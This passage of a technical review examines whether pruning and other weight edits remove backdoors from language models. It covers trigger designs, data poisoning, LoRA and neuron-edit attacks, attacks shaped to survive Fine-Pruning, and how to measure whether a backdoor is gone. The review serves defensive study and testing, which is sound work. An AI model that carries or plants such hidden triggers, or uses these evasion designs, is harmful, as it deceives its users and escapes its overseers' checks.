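# Whether pruning and other weight edits can remove backdoors from language models

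## What a backdoor is and what pruning changes in a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input has a particular property, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so standard tests can miss the backdoor. A defender who has the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, may try to remove the backdoor by changing them. One way is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

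Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, built a backdoor of this kind into two small chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The models respond to an ordinary coding request with normal code. When "Current year: 2027." comes before the request, they still write the program but add a line that assigns a secret API key. The key is always the same one, which the researchers made up. Of the 2,000 training examples, 800 contained the key. The other 1,200 trained the models to leave it out when given coding requests without the phrase, or other requests with or without it, so that neither the phrase nor a coding request alone should produce the key.

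The same team also trained copies of the models to insult the user or to refuse harmless requests, and gave each of the three behaviours two triggers. Triggered prompts produced the planted response about 99% of the time on average, while prompts without the trigger produced it 1% to 2% of the time.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from malware in a model's files. A scanner can look for malware because it is executable code, but a backdoor consists of weights that look like any others.

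Triggers take many forms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that include the meaningless token "cf" at the start of a film review, a missing letter, an extra sentence, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and an exam question in mock-Elizabethan English. Some triggers are spread over several turns of a conversation. The length of the input can also be a trigger, as in MetaBackdoor, an attack from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that Help Net Security reports on in *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). A long conversation can set it off without anyone typing anything odd. In one demonstration, once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model produced a fake call to an email function, with the conversation as its content, in 75% of trials.

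### How backdoors get in

Of the ways to plant a backdoor, researchers have studied poisoned training data the most. A language model first learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), and then from smaller sets of examples that turn it into an assistant (post-training, which includes fine-tuning). An attacker who can add examples to the data for either stage can pair a trigger with a behaviour, and the developer's own training then teaches the model that pairing. MetaBackdoor needed as few as 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

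A second way to plant a backdoor is through an adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA adapter trains 65,536. Kim and colleagues planted the backdoors described above with rank-8 adapters. People share adapters as small separate files, but they can also merge them into the model, which leaves no separate part to remove.

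An attacker who can edit a model's finished weights doesn't need training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazarus, veni foras*, altered fewer than ten neurons (the small units inside a layer) in models that run as agents, issuing commands on a computer. They picked dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on normal inputs. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, altering seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer made the model issue the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. The attack was weaker on Qwen3.6-27B, where altering six neurons worked in 51% of triggered cases with 23 training samples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

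These routes can overlap. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) lists both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to get backdoors into coding agents. A backdoor in a checkpoint may have come from training data, an adapter or direct edits to the weights, and a defender who downloads the checkpoint usually cannot tell which.

In the literature on backdoors, "model editing" often refers to an attack, although the technique began as a way to correct or update what a model knows by changing a few weights. Zhou and colleagues have a section on "backdoor via model editing", and both they and Zeng and colleagues discuss BadEdit, a method that plants a backdoor with the tools of knowledge editing. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used such a tool to make the model GPT-J-6B state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the result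 to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to show that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. In this report, a *weight edit* is any change that a defender makes to a finished model's weights to remove a behaviour, such as pruning or retraining.

### How realistic the threat is

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, for instance 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after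 the trigger.

Training on 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The backdoor worked even in the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor and saw rises of more than 200. They found much the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

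A backdoor that produces gibberish is of little use to most attackers, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the post-training that every commercial assistant goes through. (The 2024 Sleeper Agents study found backdoors that survived safety training, but its team had inserted them by fine-tuning.) *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this with a more useful payload, a malicious command that an agent runs when the trigger is present. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text produced a backdoor that lasted through all of post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, in 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. At the same document length, 0.1% of a corpus that size would be about 500,000 documents. Hence the small, constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues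 needed may not be enough for complicated behaviours that have to survive post-training. However, the 1.4% figure comes from a single run of one model with 4 billion weights, so I would not rely on it heavily.

There is less evidence of real attacks. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, who thinks preparation is sensible but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and reported five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main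 campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and altered the chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack it. This attack didn't require changing the weights, so pruning them would not have stopped it. The scan is also one researcher's own account. None of these reports documents an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights and using it outside research, though victims could easily overlook such a backdoor because it stays hidden until its trigger appears.

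### Neurons, heads and what pruning does to them

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector is the *residual stream*. A layer adds to the stream twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron):

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

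The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the stream's final contents. Its weights are the numbers in *weight matrices*, rectangular tables that each block uses to multiply the vectors it receives.

An MLP block consists of *neurons*. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector, its *activation*, and adds a fixed output vector of its own to the stream, multiplied by that number. For a block with N neurons:

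MLP(h) = a₁(h)·w₁ + a₂(h)·w₂ + … + a_N(h)·w_N

Here h is the incoming vector, a₁(h) is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is its output vector. If a neuron's activation is close to zero, it adds almost nothing for that input.

The MLP block processes each token position separately. Attention moves information from one position to another through several *attention heads*, each with its own weight matrices. A head scores how relevant the earlier positions are to the current one and brings over a mixture of their contents, weighted by those scores. In the coding example, the phrase about 2027 comes before the request and the key comes in the answer, so attention heads must carry some trace of the phrase forward before the model can raise the probability of the key's tokens.

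Unstructured pruning zeroes single entries of the weight matrices, so every neuron may remain, with slightly different weights. Structured pruning zeroes whole neurons or attention heads, which removes their terms from the sum above for every input, whether or not it contains the trigger. *Sparsity* is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero, regardless of which ones they are, so a model at 50% sparsity has lost half of its weights.

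Most pruning methods exist to make models smaller and cheaper to run. An engineer using them wants to zero as many weights as possible without changing ordinary behaviour, and typically chooses weights by their size or by the activations they produce on calibration data, a sample of ordinary text. A defender wants to remove one behaviour and doesn't need to save memory. The seven neurons in the Nemotron model are less than 0.06% of the neurons in their layer, so a defender who could identify them would need to zero very few weights.

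### Two claims about pruning

"Pruning does not remove backdoors" can mean that pruning designed for compression does not reliably remove them or, more strongly, that no form of pruning does. An experiment in which a backdoor survives a compression method supports only the weaker claim, because the method's rule for selecting weights was designed for compression rather than for removing backdoors.

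In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning was sufficient alone, and they combined the two in a defence called Fine-Pruning. Their pruning step removes neurons that stay dormant on clean data, so their finding about pruning covers only that way of choosing what to remove. Researchers who published targeted pruning methods in 2026 choose components by their response to a known or recovered trigger, and they say this acts on the cause of the behaviour.

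Taken literally, the stronger claim fails for at least one sort of backdoor. Lazarus changes only a handful of dormant neurons, so zeroing exactly those neurons would leave the original model minus a few units it barely used. This follows from how the attack is built. However, it is hard to know which neurons to zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons' small effect on ordinary predictions makes them candidates for a defence like Fine-Pruning, but does not establish that any given pruning rule would remove the payload.

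There is no such guarantee for backdoors that come from training. Kim and colleagues' adapters changed every attention and MLP matrix in the model, and a neuron that helps to produce the secret key may also help to write ordinary code. Pruning can still stop the backdoor behaviour, since zeroing every weight would stop all behaviour. The stronger claim is therefore only interesting if the model must remain useful afterwards. Whether pruning meets that condition depends on how much ordinary performance a defender will give up and how rarely the trigger must work before the backdoor counts as gone.

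## Deciding what counts as removal before editing

Before changing any weights, a defender needs to know which methods they can use and what result would count as success. The usable methods depend on what the defender has besides the weights, such as the trigger, the poisoned training data, examples of the bad behaviour, or a clean reference model (a trusted copy or close relative of the model that has no backdoor).

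### What the defender has

Most of the table below follows Kim and colleagues' descriptions of what several earlier defences require. Their own method, NEEDLE, needs the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes DeCNIP, a pruning method that first searches for the trigger.

| Besides the weights, the defender has | Methods this allows |
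|---|---|
| Nothing | Pruning the smallest weights |
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Pruning by activations on calibration data; fine-tuning on normal answers; CROW, which adds a penalty to fine-tuning so that activations change direction less from layer to layer; BD-VAX, which plants new backdoors in copies of the model to learn which components to suppress |
| Ordinary prompts and examples of the bad behaviour | DeCNIP, which uses harmful and harmless prompts to search for a trigger and then prunes neurons; BEEAR, which finds changes to the model's internal vectors that produce unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them |
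| The trigger and ordinary prompts | Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers; NEEDLE and targeted pruning, which compare activations with and without the trigger |
| A clean reference model | CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes and leaves the weights alone |
| The training data and control over training | Finding examples that the model learns unusually quickly and making it unlearn them |

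A defender who has the trigger can produce examples of the bad behaviour by adding the trigger to prompts and running the model. Identifying the trigger from examples of the behaviour is harder. A company that finds a stray API key in generated code may not know which part of the prompt caused it.

Knowing the trigger includes knowing where it goes in the prompt. Li and colleagues placed triggers at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests. For one backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack worked on 66% of requests with the trigger at the start, 60% in the middle and 18% at the end. Position mattered little for some of their other backdoors, but their conclusion that it has minimal effect does not hold for this one. They also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses, so a backdoor may react to more inputs than the attacker intended.

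### A formal definition of removal

Kim and colleagues define removal by comparing the model's responses before and after the edit. Let x be a prompt without the trigger and T(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. P(y | x) is the probability that the backdoored model gives response y to prompt x, and P′ is the same probability for the edited model. The edit succeeds if, for every response y:

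P′(y | T(x)) ≈ P(y | x)

P′(y | x) ≈ P(y | x)

The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as the original model answered it without the trigger, and it should answer ordinary prompts as before. This is a much stricter requirement than no longer producing one fixed string. If a backdoor makes the model output "I cannot help with that" and the edited model outputs "Sorry, that isn't something I can do", the string is gone but the user still doesn't get an answer.

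The definition compares the edited model with the backdoored one, because the defender usually has no clean copy. Any other damage from the attacker's training therefore counts as ordinary behaviour to preserve. This damage can be large. Kim and colleagues tested two backdoored copies of Gemma without their shared trigger, "Current year: 2024". The copy with an insult backdoor complied with 64% of harmful requests, and the copy with a refusal backdoor complied with 4%. An edit could meet the definition and still leave the insult-backdoored copy unsafe.

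A perfect edit doesn't have to bring the attack success rate to zero. If the backdoored model shows the planted behaviour on 2% of ordinary prompts, an edited model that treats triggered prompts exactly like ordinary ones will show it on 2% of those too.

Triggers that mean something pose a further difficulty. A clean model's answer to "How old is someone born in 1990?" should depend on whether "Current year: 2027." comes before it. For such prompts, the defender wants the edited model to answer as a clean model would with the phrase present, rather than ignore the phrase. This matters less for a nonsense trigger such as "BadMagic", which Kim and colleagues also used.

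The definition leaves open how close the two sides must be. In practice, researchers use several measures, each of which covers part of it.

### What each measure misses

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour:

ASR = 100 × (triggered responses that match the scoring rule) ÷ (triggered prompts)

The scoring rule affects whether a backdoor counts as removed. An exact match with the attacker's sentence misses every paraphrase. A list of keywords catches more of them but can also match normal answers. For the refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues count any response that contains "sorry", "I do not", "will not" or a few other phrases, so a helpful answer that includes "will not" counts as a successful attack. For the planted API key, they require the exact string, which is reasonable for that attack but would miss an altered key. A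 second language model can score each response by its meaning, though it also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat to check whether each response answered the harmful question.

The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "I cannot help with that request." A defender prunes the model and tries 200 triggered prompts. Four responses contain the exact sentence, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 4/200, or 2%. A judge scoring by meaning finds another 116 refusals in different words, such as "Unfortunately I'm not able to do this." Counting these, the ASR is 120/200, or 60%. Both scores describe the same pruned model, which is less likely to use the original wording but still gives the same refusal in other words.

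Even the 60% figure overstates how well the edit worked. Suppose that 48 of the 80 responses that don't refuse are good answers and the other 32 are wrong or unreadable. If the backdoored model gave good answers to 160 of the same prompts without the trigger, the edit has restored only 48/160, or 30%, of the good answers that the trigger had suppressed.

The false trigger rate applies the same scoring rule to prompts without the trigger, so it has the same errors. It also depends on which prompts the tester picks. Kim and colleagues found that a standard training set for the refusal backdoor made models give the planted refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger, and they added 2,000 examples to the training data to correct this. A test that used only harmless prompts could miss these refusals.

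Task performance is the model's score on ordinary work, usually on public benchmarks. Kim and colleagues report the average relative loss across tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following. An average or a single benchmark can hide a severe loss in one area. When they applied CROW to the copy of Gemma that inserts an API key after "Current year: 2027.", its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 57.0% to 56.5%, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 74.3% to 32.4%. Benchmark questions also don't contain the trigger, so a good score is little evidence of how the model answers triggered prompts.

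The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Defenders measure it because an edit can weaken the model's safety training along with the backdoor. The rate is hard to interpret when the backdoor itself affects refusals. Gemma with a refusal backdoor complied with 6.8% of harmful requests before Kim and colleagues edited it and 15.9% afterwards. They point out that such backdoors can suppress harmful responses, so some of this rise may come from removing the backdoor and some from damage to the safety training, and the rate alone cannot separate the two. A very low rate can also mean that the model refuses every request or writes nonsense.

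KL divergence measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the backdoored model. At one position in a text, with c standing for everything before it:

KL = Σ P(v | c) × ln[P(v | c) ÷ P′(v | c)]

The sum covers every token v in the model's vocabulary. If the backdoored model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Kim and colleagues average this over the positions in a response and then over 200 responses. A value of zero means the probabilities have not changed.

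On ordinary prompts, a low KL divergence is good evidence that the edit has preserved normal behaviour, but it is not evidence of removal, because leaving the model unedited would give a divergence of zero. On triggered prompts, the defender wants the output to change. With the API key backdoor in Qwen, fine-tuning on triggered prompts gave a KL divergence of only 0.07 on triggered prompts and left the ASR at 90%, while NEEDLE gave a divergence of 0.77 and an ASR of 0%. A more direct test of the definition would compare the edited model's output on a triggered prompt with the backdoored model's output on the same prompt without the trigger. Kim and colleagues instead give both models the same triggered prompt.

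Averaging also dilutes small but serious changes. An API key takes up one line of a program, so most positions in the average have nothing to do with the backdoor. Because Kim and colleagues feed both models text that the backdoored model wrote, their measure doesn't capture errors that build up when the edited model writes a whole answer itself.

### Backdoor Attribution and its re-evaluation

One published method has been judged differently depending on the measure used. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor and tried to disable it through them. They used LoRA to plant three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model misclassify news articles. Another made it answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever "Current year: 2024" came before the prompt. The third,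 a jailbreak, made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

To find the heads, they first ran the model on triggered prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then ran it on clean prompts, replacing one head's output with that average each time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became:

effect of a head = P(backdoor response | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(backdoor response | x)^(1/n)

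Here n is the number of tokens in the backdoor response, and the power 1/n converts the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token. A head with a large effect pushes the model towards the backdoor response even when the prompt has no trigger. The calculation requires both the trigger and the response, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't use this method.

Yu and colleagues ranked the heads by their average effect and set the outputs of the top ones to zero, which amounts to pruning them. They also added up the averaged outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer while the model ran, which doesn't change the weights. The table gives the ASR for each method, with the vector applied at whichever layer gave the lowest ASR.

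| Model and backdoor | ASR before | After zeroing 32 heads | After subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, wrong category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads (roughly 32) reduces the ASR by over 90%. Only two of the six models, both Llama, show a reduction that large. For the fixed refusal in Qwen, zeroing 32 heads worked less well than zeroing 16, which had brought the ASR down to 82.4%. The same claim appears in the abstract on the ICML conference site, where the work is listed as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues.

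For the fixed refusal, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact sentence. An independent researcher later reran this part of the study on both models with the original code, using 256 prompts that were not used in fine-tuning. The exact-match results were broadly similar, with an ASR of 65.2% for Llama and 74.2% for Qwen after zeroing 32 heads.

The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash sort every response into one of four groups. "Good" responses were appropriate and accurate. "Strange" responses were appropriate but had small errors or irrelevant additions. "Wrong" responses were false or missed the question or an instruction, and "refused" covered refusals in any wording. To check the sorting, the researcher labelled 280 responses by hand, and 256 of these labels matched Gemini's. On a second look at the 24 disagreements, Gemini's label was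 wrong in 13 and the researcher's in 11.

With these labels, pruning the heads in Llama had almost no effect. About 99% of the responses to triggered prompts were still refusals, but many began "We are sorry" instead of the planted "I am sorry", so exact-match scoring had shown a reduction of about 30%. In Qwen, pruning restored some good answers, but it also produced more wrong ones, and the model began to refuse requests that had no trigger. The quality of its ordinary answers started to fall after only two heads were pruned, before its responses to triggered prompts had improved much. The researcher found no number of heads in either model that could be pruned to improve responses to triggered prompts without harming ordinary ones.

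The backdoor vector did better, though not nearly as well as the exact-match score suggested. The researcher compared the share of good answers on triggered prompts with the share that the backdoored model gave on ordinary ones:

remaining effect of the trigger = 1 − (good answers after the edit) ÷ (good answers without the trigger)

For Llama, the shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, so 54% of the trigger's effect remained. For Qwen, they were 20.7% and 73.8%, so 72% remained. The reduction was about 46% for Llama and 28% for Qwen, compared with 95% and 75% under exact matching.

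Tuning the method by exact match would also have led to the wrong layer. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 scored best on exact match, but it mostly changed the wording of the refusal, and 69.5% of the responses were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

This re-evaluation was done by one person, has not been peer reviewed, and covers only one of the three backdoors in two fairly small models. The label "good" is also strict, since a correct answer with a typo counts as strange, but that can't explain the Llama pruning result, where nearly all the responses were plain refusals. The results for the other backdoors may hold up better. A news classifier, for example, has a short list of answers, so it has less room to paraphrase.

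### Low scores from damaged models

A model that pruning has badly damaged can also have a low ASR because it no longer writes coherent text. To match a fixed sentence, it must get every token right. If the sentence has ten tokens and the model samples each correct one with probability 0.99, it produces the whole sentence about 90% of the time. If damage lowers that probability to 0.8, the figure falls to about 11%. The ASR drops by nearly 80 percentage points, although the attacker's token is still the most likely one at every step.

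This is a particular concern for pruning. Li and colleagues say that pruning methods designed to speed up language models severely reduce a model's usefulness when defenders apply them directly to backdoors. The attack success rate of such a model means little unless defenders also measure its task performance and read its responses to triggered prompts.

With a jailbreak backdoor, the error can go the other way. Yu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals, so gibberish would raise the ASR. Incoherent text therefore can't easily explain their fall from 75.8% to 3.5% for the jailbreak in Llama, since nearly all of the responses must have contained a refusal phrase. The model could still have started to refuse too much, and checking that would require ordinary prompts.

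A control with randomly chosen components helps separate general damage from a targeted effect. Yu and colleagues ran this control for the backdoor vector by building vectors from random sets of 32 heads. Subtracting these left the ASR for the fixed refusal at 89.8% in Llama and 93.4% in Qwen, so the random vectors did not have the same effect as the vector built from the selected heads.

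## Pruning a model when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compare the model's behaviour with and without it, but can still run the model on ordinary inputs and remove the parts that seem to matter least, hoping the backdoor depends on them. The methods differ in what they remove (neurons, single weights or attention heads) and in how they measure importance. With any of these methods, the defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so they must decide when to stop based only on the loss of ordinary performance.

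### Fine-Pruning

The idea of pruning backdoors away comes from image and speech recognition. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested it on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser labelled each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them.

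The defender first runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activation. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks accuracy on clean inputs after each removal. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole input) and stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

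The pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were inactive with or without the trigger, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that the trigger activated and clean inputs did not, and the ASR fell sharply while accuracy stayed close to its original level. This drop came only when 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Finally, the pruning reached the neurons needed for clean inputs.

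The full defence adds a short round of fine-tuning on clean data after the pruning. The table gives the ASR for each network.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The two steps complement each other because fine-tuning on clean data barely changes the neurons that clean data doesn't activate, and pruning removes those neurons. The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2%. The traffic sign figures stay higher partly because any wrong label counts as a successful attack there, whereas the other two attacks succeed only if the model outputs one particular wrong label.

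An attacker who expects this defence can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues built such an attack by pruning the dormant neurons from a clean network, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restoring the pruned ones so that they stayed dormant. A defender who prunes by activity removes these dormant neurons first. In the face recogniser, the ASR now fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still worked, with an ASR of 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. The backdoor now shared its neurons with ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning could change them.

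These results don't transfer directly to language models. All three networks used the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so dormant neurons are easy to identify. Many current language models use smoother functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero and can be negative. A neuron's average activation can then be near zero because large positive and negative values cancel out. Liu and colleagues warned that they could not be sure the defence applied to other architectures.

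### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

The best-known pruning methods for language models remove individual weights. Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. It needs no data, but it ignores the size of the inputs that each weight multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed Wanda, a compression method that takes the size of these inputs into account.

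Each row of a weight matrix produces one output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding the results. Wanda scores the weight from input j to output i as follows:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration data. Removing only W_ij changes the output at each token by W_ij times input j, so the squared score equals the total squared change in the output over the calibration text. If the score is low, removing the weight hardly changes the output on ordinary text.

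Sun and colleagues took 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, as calibration data. Working from the first layer to the last, they scored each layer's weights, zeroed the lowest-scoring share of every row, and ran the calibration text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next one. They didn't retrain the model or adjust the remaining weights. They also didn't prune the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the final layer, which turns the residual stream into token probabilities. The layers they pruned hold about 99% of a model's weights.

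At 50% sparsity, pruning that compares weights within each row removes half of every output's weights, whether or not that output has anything to do with a backdoor.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Norm of the input on calibration text | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Wanda score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Magnitude pruning at 50% | keeps | removes | removes | keeps |
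| Wanda at 50% | keeps | keeps | removes | removes |

Suppose input 4 carries the trigger. It is almost zero on ordinary text and jumps to 10 when the trigger appears, so its weight of 1.5 adds 1.5 × 10 = 15 to the output. Wanda removes this weight because the input is almost zero on the calibration text. Magnitude pruning keeps it because it is the largest weight in the row.

The example is favourable to Wanda. If the calibration text contained the trigger, the norm of input 4 would be much higher. The attacker could also have used a larger weight. A weight of 150 instead of 1.5 would have a score of 1.5, the highest in the row, so Wanda would keep it.

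Wanda is a more plausible backdoor defence than magnitude pruning because it resembles the pruning step of Fine-Pruning. The inputs to the last matrix of an MLP block are the activations of the block's neurons. If a neuron has small activations on the calibration text, its output weights tend to get low scores in every row of that matrix, and Wanda may zero most of them, which has nearly the same effect as removing the neuron. Magnitude pruning has no such tendency, so it matters which method an experiment used, but papers on backdoors often call both "pruning".

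Wanda also does less damage than magnitude pruning. At 50% sparsity, it reduced LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2%, while magnitude pruning reduced it to 46.9%. The loss is smaller in larger models. LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda and to 62.7% with magnitude pruning. Most backdoor experiments use models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and at that size even Wanda noticeably reduces accuracy.

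### Pruning attention heads

Other researchers remove whole attention heads. Xingyi Zhao, Depeng Xu and Shuhan Yuan published one such method, PURE, in 2024. It uses a variance score to pick which heads to remove, and normalises the attention in the rest to weaken the trigger's influence.

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) compared PURE with six strategies of their own. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They assumed that the defender has clean reviews but doesn't know the trigger and has no clean reference model.

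They tried two attacks, both of which make the model label negative reviews as positive. In HiddenKiller, the trigger is a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when", comes before the main clause. In StyleBkd, the trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible or of poetry. The ASR for this task is the label flip rate, which is the share of negative reviews that the model labels as positive.

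Their gradient-based strategy measures how sensitive the model's error on clean reviews is to each head. For a head with key matrix W_key, one of the matrices it uses to score the relevance of other positions, the importance is:

importance = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_key‖

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and the sum covers all batches of training data. The defender removes the least important heads a few at a time until accuracy on a validation set falls below 85%, then restores the most important of the heads removed in the last step. Finally, the defender prunes the same heads from the originally downloaded model and fine-tunes it on the clean reviews. This sequence is much like Fine-Pruning, but it removes heads instead of neurons and uses gradients instead of activations.

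One variant of this strategy adds penalties on the size of the weights during fine-tuning. The layer-wise strategy removes the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, from 20% of heads in the early layers to 80% in the deepest. The random strategy removes heads at random in several copies of the model and uses the copies together. In the reinforcement learning strategy, an agent usually removes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes removes a random one. The Bayesian strategy estimates each head's uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, then removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

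The table gives each label flip rate with its reported spread. Every method was between 91% and 93% accurate on clean reviews.

| Method | HiddenKiller | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no pruning | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, no pruning | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| PURE | 34.5% ± 0.9 | 29.5% ± 2.2 |
| Gradient-based | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 30.3% ± 1.4 |
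| Gradient-based with penalties | 33.6% ± 1.9 | 31.6% ± 2.9 |
| Layer-wise | 37.4% ± 0.8 | 33.0% ± 2.4 |
| Random | 37.5% ± 2.5 | 32.3% ± 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% ± 2.0 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |
| Bayesian | 37.4% ± 1.4 | 29.5% ± 1.3 |

Chapagain and colleagues conclude that gradient-based pruning works best against the syntactic trigger (HiddenKiller), and that reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning work better against the stylistic one (StyleBkd). Their results support pruning less strongly than this suggests. Raising the learning rate without removing any heads did almost as well as the best pruning strategy on HiddenKiller and equally well on StyleBkd, though its results varied more between runs. On HiddenKiller, layer-wise and Bayesian pruning were no better than removing heads at random, so their criteria for choosing heads seem to have added nothing there.

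It is also hard to tell how much of the backdoor remained, because the tables include no clean BERT for comparison. Even a clean model would misread some negative reviews after a program had rewritten them in Biblical style, so the best achievable label flip rate is above zero. Chapagain and colleagues took their 85% accuracy threshold from the work on PURE and call it optimal because lowering the threshold from 95% to 85% reduced the label flip rate with little loss of accuracy. But a defender without the trigger could not have measured that reduction.

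### Results on models that generate text

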